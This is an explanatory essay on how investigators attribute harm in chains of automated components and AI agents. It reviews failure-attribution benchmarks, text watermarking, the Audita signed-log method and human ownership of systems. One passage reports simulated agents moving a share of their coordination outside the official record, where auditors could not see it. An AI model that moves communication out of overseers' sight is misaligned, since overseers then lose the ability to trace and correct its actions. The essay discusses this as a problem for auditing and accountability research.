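Before anyone can pay for a harm or repair the system behind it, somebody has to work out what happened inside the chain. An investigator looking into the ferry passenger's lost payment would need to know:

- what each component received that night
- which version of each component was running, and with what settings
- what each component passed on
- what each component had permission to do without approval
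- whether her payment would have continued if one step had gone differently

Good records can answer everything except the last question. For that, the investigator has to run the case again with one step changed.

Investigators can easily overlook which version of a program was running on each machine. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes through a rule-based trading program. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, found that a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, which the new orders activated. Anyone who tested only the new code afterwards could have concluded that it worked.

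In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues distinguish records from a system, such as logs, from records about it, such as risk assessments and notes on how an organisation built it. Robodebt's investigators needed both, because a log could show that the system had averaged someone's income, but only drafts and emails could show which officials knew of the legal objection. The paper's survey of 100 practitioners found that some employees resist this kind of record-keeping. Officials who expect an inquiry to read their messages may phone instead of writing.

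### The first error and the decisive error

Suppose three organisations run the components that stop the ferry passenger's payment:

| Component | Run by | What it did | If somebody corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel search | Data company | Reported that she left on 3 May, when she left on 13 May, and found no return flight | Payment still stops |
| Residence assessment | Software supplier | Turned "no return flight found" into "emigrated: yes" | Payment continues |
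| Payment program | Benefit agency | Stopped the payment because the answer was yes | It followed its instructions, so there is no error to correct |

The wrong date came first but made no difference, because both dates were more than twelve weeks earlier. The error that mattered was the supplier's. But suppose the supplier had asked to add "unknown" as a possible answer, and the agency had refused because its staff would have had to look into those cases. The agency would then deserve most of the blame, even though its own component worked perfectly and the log doesn't record the refusal.

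Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by what a correction would have changed. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0,

where the later steps follow from the correction. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. If two mistakes would each have caused the failure alone, neither meets it, because correcting one leaves the other in place.

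*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which three AI agents had to find the character missing from a short computer program. One agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's commands, and another passed them on without checking. The third agent then invented the answer "k", but the missing character was a backtick. According to Wang and colleagues, the invention was the decisive error because correcting either earlier mistake would have helped but not fixed the answer. They estimated the effects of these corrections with a language model and did not run the agents again.

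### How well language models find the error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 teams of AI agents. The teams had to answer general questions, often by searching the web, and each failure was a wrong answer that harmed nobody. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in the log of each failure. At first they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgments.

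GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then looked for the same errors. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time but was worse than a random guess at finding the right step. It found the step most often when it read one step at a time, but only 14.2% of the time, and its accuracy at naming the agent fell to about 32%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

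The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across all the failures of one hand-built team, each method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. That could help an operator decide which component to repair first, but it would not show what had happened in the ferry passenger's case.

Two later methods do considerably better on the same logs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model on more than 2,000 failures. They collected these by correcting failed runs at one step after another until a correction produced a success, and by planting errors in successful runs. DCFA, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses existing models without further training. It maps which steps depended on which others, and then estimates how much correcting each suspect step would have helped. The table shows how often each method found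 the decisive step:

| Method | Had the correct answer to the question | Program-built teams (126 failures) | Hand-built team (58 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | Yes | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | No | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer | Yes | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| AgenTracer | No | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| DCFA, average of six models | Yes | 44.8% | 20.7% |

The test conditions match only partly. Wang and colleagues gave DCFA the correct answers and did not compare it with AgenTracer. The fairest comparison is with AgenTracer's results when it also had the answers, and there the two do about equally well. On the hand-built team, AgenTracer found 12 of the 58 decisive steps, and DCFA found an average of 12. DCFA got its best result, 53% on the program-built teams, with the model DeepSeek-R1.

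The two papers also report different results for older methods. When DeepSeek-R1 read a whole log at once, it found the decisive step in about 30% of the program-built teams' failures in the AgenTracer paper but 17% in the DCFA paper, so a two-point difference between the papers means very little.

An investigation that follows a successful complaint can reasonably give a method the correct answer, because by then the agency knows that the claimant had not emigrated. A program that monitors a chain for unreported errors can't realistically be given that answer. Newer models may do better than any of these, but when a method picks the wrong step almost half the time, its results can give an investigator leads but are poor evidence against anyone.

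### Marked text and signed records

These methods all need the complete log, which may be missing once somebody has copied an agent's text into an email or report. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) put the evidence into the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that makes it slightly more likely to use certain words. An auditor who holds all the keys can check which agent's key best fits each stretch of text. Where the best fit changes, another agent probably took over the writing.

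In conversations among four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. A language model guessing from the text alone assigned 19% to 32% correctly. The marks had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy in arithmetic and school maths. Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When's logs, which reduced the whole-log method's accuracy at naming the responsible agent from 54% to 4%. With marked text, accuracy rose to 24%.

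Heavy rewriting wears away the marks, which is a serious weakness in a chain. If the benefit agency used AI agents, the last one would write the letter in its own words. The letter would probably carry that agent's mark and reveal little about the agent that had concluded the passenger had emigrated. A flag or a score contains too little text to mark.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose keeping a secure record of every message instead. The sender signs each message, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. A recorder seals the messages in batches, so that nobody can later alter or remove one without leaving a trace. After a harm, Audita looks for the smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented it, and runs the case again to check. Each message in that set gets a grade of

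ρ = 1 ÷ (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of messages that must change together and |W| is the number of others that the test has to hold fixed. Suppose two offices each send a careless flag, and either flag is enough to stop the payment. Both flags must change to save the payment, so each office gets a grade of 1/2. Under Jiang and Naumov's definition, neither office would be responsible if they acted at the same time.

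Audita finds a sender at fault only if the sender caused the harm and broke a duty registered in advance. Whoever writes the list of duties therefore has a great deal of influence. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but kept the facts the same, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. The agency that refused to allow "unknown" as an answer would probably escape blame unless somebody had registered a duty to allow it.

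Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems, with planted faults, and on simulated robot incidents modelled on 42 public accident records. They have not tested it on real robots or on systems in everyday use. In the main simulated incidents, Audita's division of responsibility exactly matched the one its designers had defined as correct.

The results on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault are more persuasive. Audita found no one at fault in any of them, while language models acting as judges identified an agent as being at fault every time, although the prompt allowed them to answer "none". But Audita's advantage depends on rerunning the case. It couldn't do this with Who&When's logs, and there it identified the right agent 41% of the time, no better than the judges. An operator that rents a commercial model whose answers vary can't repeat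 a run exactly either.

#### If an organisation refuses to share its logs

Marked text can still help an auditor when an organisation withholds its logs, because the auditor needs only the text and the keys. But the organisation must have marked its agents' output and registered their keys beforehand, and an organisation that expects trouble could decline to do either.

Du and Chen deleted records and let agents communicate outside the official channel, but they did not test a refusal. When records were missing, Audita reported a range of possible grades instead of a single one. The range always contained the right grade, and Audita identified who wrote each missing message. When agents moved 31% of their coordination outside the record, Audita could not detect 0.157 of the responsibility on its scale, but it did not assign that responsibility to anyone else.

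An organisation that refused to hand over anything would leave a much larger gap. Audita could show where the organisation's part of the record should have been, but not what had happened there. A deployer can reduce this risk by making access to logs a condition of the contract before it connects a supplier's component. A victim usually has no such contract and may need a court order to get the logs.

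### Which measure prevents which failure

Tracing can help prevent the next failure. AgenTracer's feedback improved the performance of existing teams of agents by 4.8% to 14.2% on further attempts. In Du and Chen's simulations, a repair guided by Audita averted 2.4 times as much physical harm as a random repair of the same size. Both results come from laboratory tasks, and both methods need a failure to analyze.

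Some failures can be found before launch. Checks at handoffs removed most of the planted errors in Singh and Pawar's experiment. Such checks can catch a false figure, but not a harmful combination of components that all work as specified. Finding one requires testing the whole chain, for example with an invented claimant who comes home by ferry.

Organisations also have to retest the whole chain when it changes. HMRC moved the payroll check and lengthened the search period between its Child Benefit pilot and the rollout, so it launched a different process from the one it had piloted. The same can easily happen with AI agents. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025), a consultancy report, warns that organisations may give a successful agent more autonomy without a comprehensive review.

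Testing will miss some errors, but an automatic limit can stop them from spreading. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash is a documented example. Knight Capital had limits on its trading positions, but they did not automatically stop new orders. The benefit agency expects about 1,000 cheats among its claimants, so a limit of 1,000 suspensions would stop the chain long before it suspended all 5,850 flagged people. Such a limit would not detect a chain that wrongly suspends three people a day.

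Delaying a cut-off gives people a chance to respond before they lose money. HMRC now gives claimants a month to reply. Had it done so in its first rollout, about 14,000 eligible people could have proved their eligibility before losing a payment. The delay also means another month of payments to people who really have left the country. A delay does little good if the system treats silence as proof, as Robodebt did, because many people never see the letter.

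Notice and appeal let people correct errors that the designers did not foresee. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before stopping their payments, partly because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing. But an appeal helps only people who file one, and the families suing UnitedHealth say hardly any patients did.

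The tribunal hearing Robodebt appeals could reverse a debt, but Human Services went on averaging everyone else's income. An agency that loses an appeal should therefore have to look for other people affected by the same error. Ana never received a decision she could appeal, so only a test comparing who saw the job advertisement could reveal the problem.

### A named owner for every chain

Somebody has to be able to order these measures, and one proposal is to name that person in advance. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group published the views of 29 experts on AI governance. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72% agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers, while 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. One panellist, Katia Walsh, thought that treating agents this way might be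 fine when little was at stake.

In their article about the panel, Elizabeth Renieris and three colleagues recommended, "Name a human accountable for every decision." This was their own recommendation, and the experts did not vote on whether each chain should have a named owner. Renieris and her colleagues argued that courts, regulators and boards need somebody to hold responsible. They also recommended that developers, deployers and the people who define an agent's task share responsibility.

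SmarterArticles objects that naming a responsible person is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. The named person may become a moral crumple zone, an employee who approved a system but did not design it, cannot inspect it and has little power to stop it. Debra Singleton, the Michigan manager sued over debt collections she could not stop, was in a similar position.

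One person also cannot literally answer for every decision in a large system. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 letters a week, someone working 40 hours would have had about seven seconds for each. An owner can more reasonably answer for the chain's rules and connections, and for whether anyone tested it.

The best reply to the scapegoat objection is that an owner must have authority, a budget and the right to stop the system. Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, similarly concludes from a survey of 2,891 European leaders that good governance depends less on naming an owner than on who has the right to make decisions, how the organisation judges performance and what authority managers have. A survey of leaders can't show that such arrangements prevent harm. Srinivasan and colleagues' experimental work with AI agents provides some support, since a safety lead that could change any file helped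 more reliably than telling every coder that it was responsible. Nobody has shown that human owners would have the same effect.

If a caseworker at the benefit agency needs 20 minutes to look into a flag, 5,850 flags take 1,950 hours, about a year's work for one person. An owner who cannot pay for that work can only choose between suspending people without checking and ignoring the flags. Her right to stop the chain also does little good if she first needs permission from a manager whose targets depend on the chain's savings. She must be able to disconnect a supplier's component even if she has no control over it.

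One owner may not be enough when several departments use the same platform. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* recommends separate accountability for the platform and for the work people do with it. That is sensible, but somebody still has to own the connection between the two. The ferry passenger lost her payment because a form allowed only "yes" or "no". A platform owner and a payments manager could each assume the form was the other's job.
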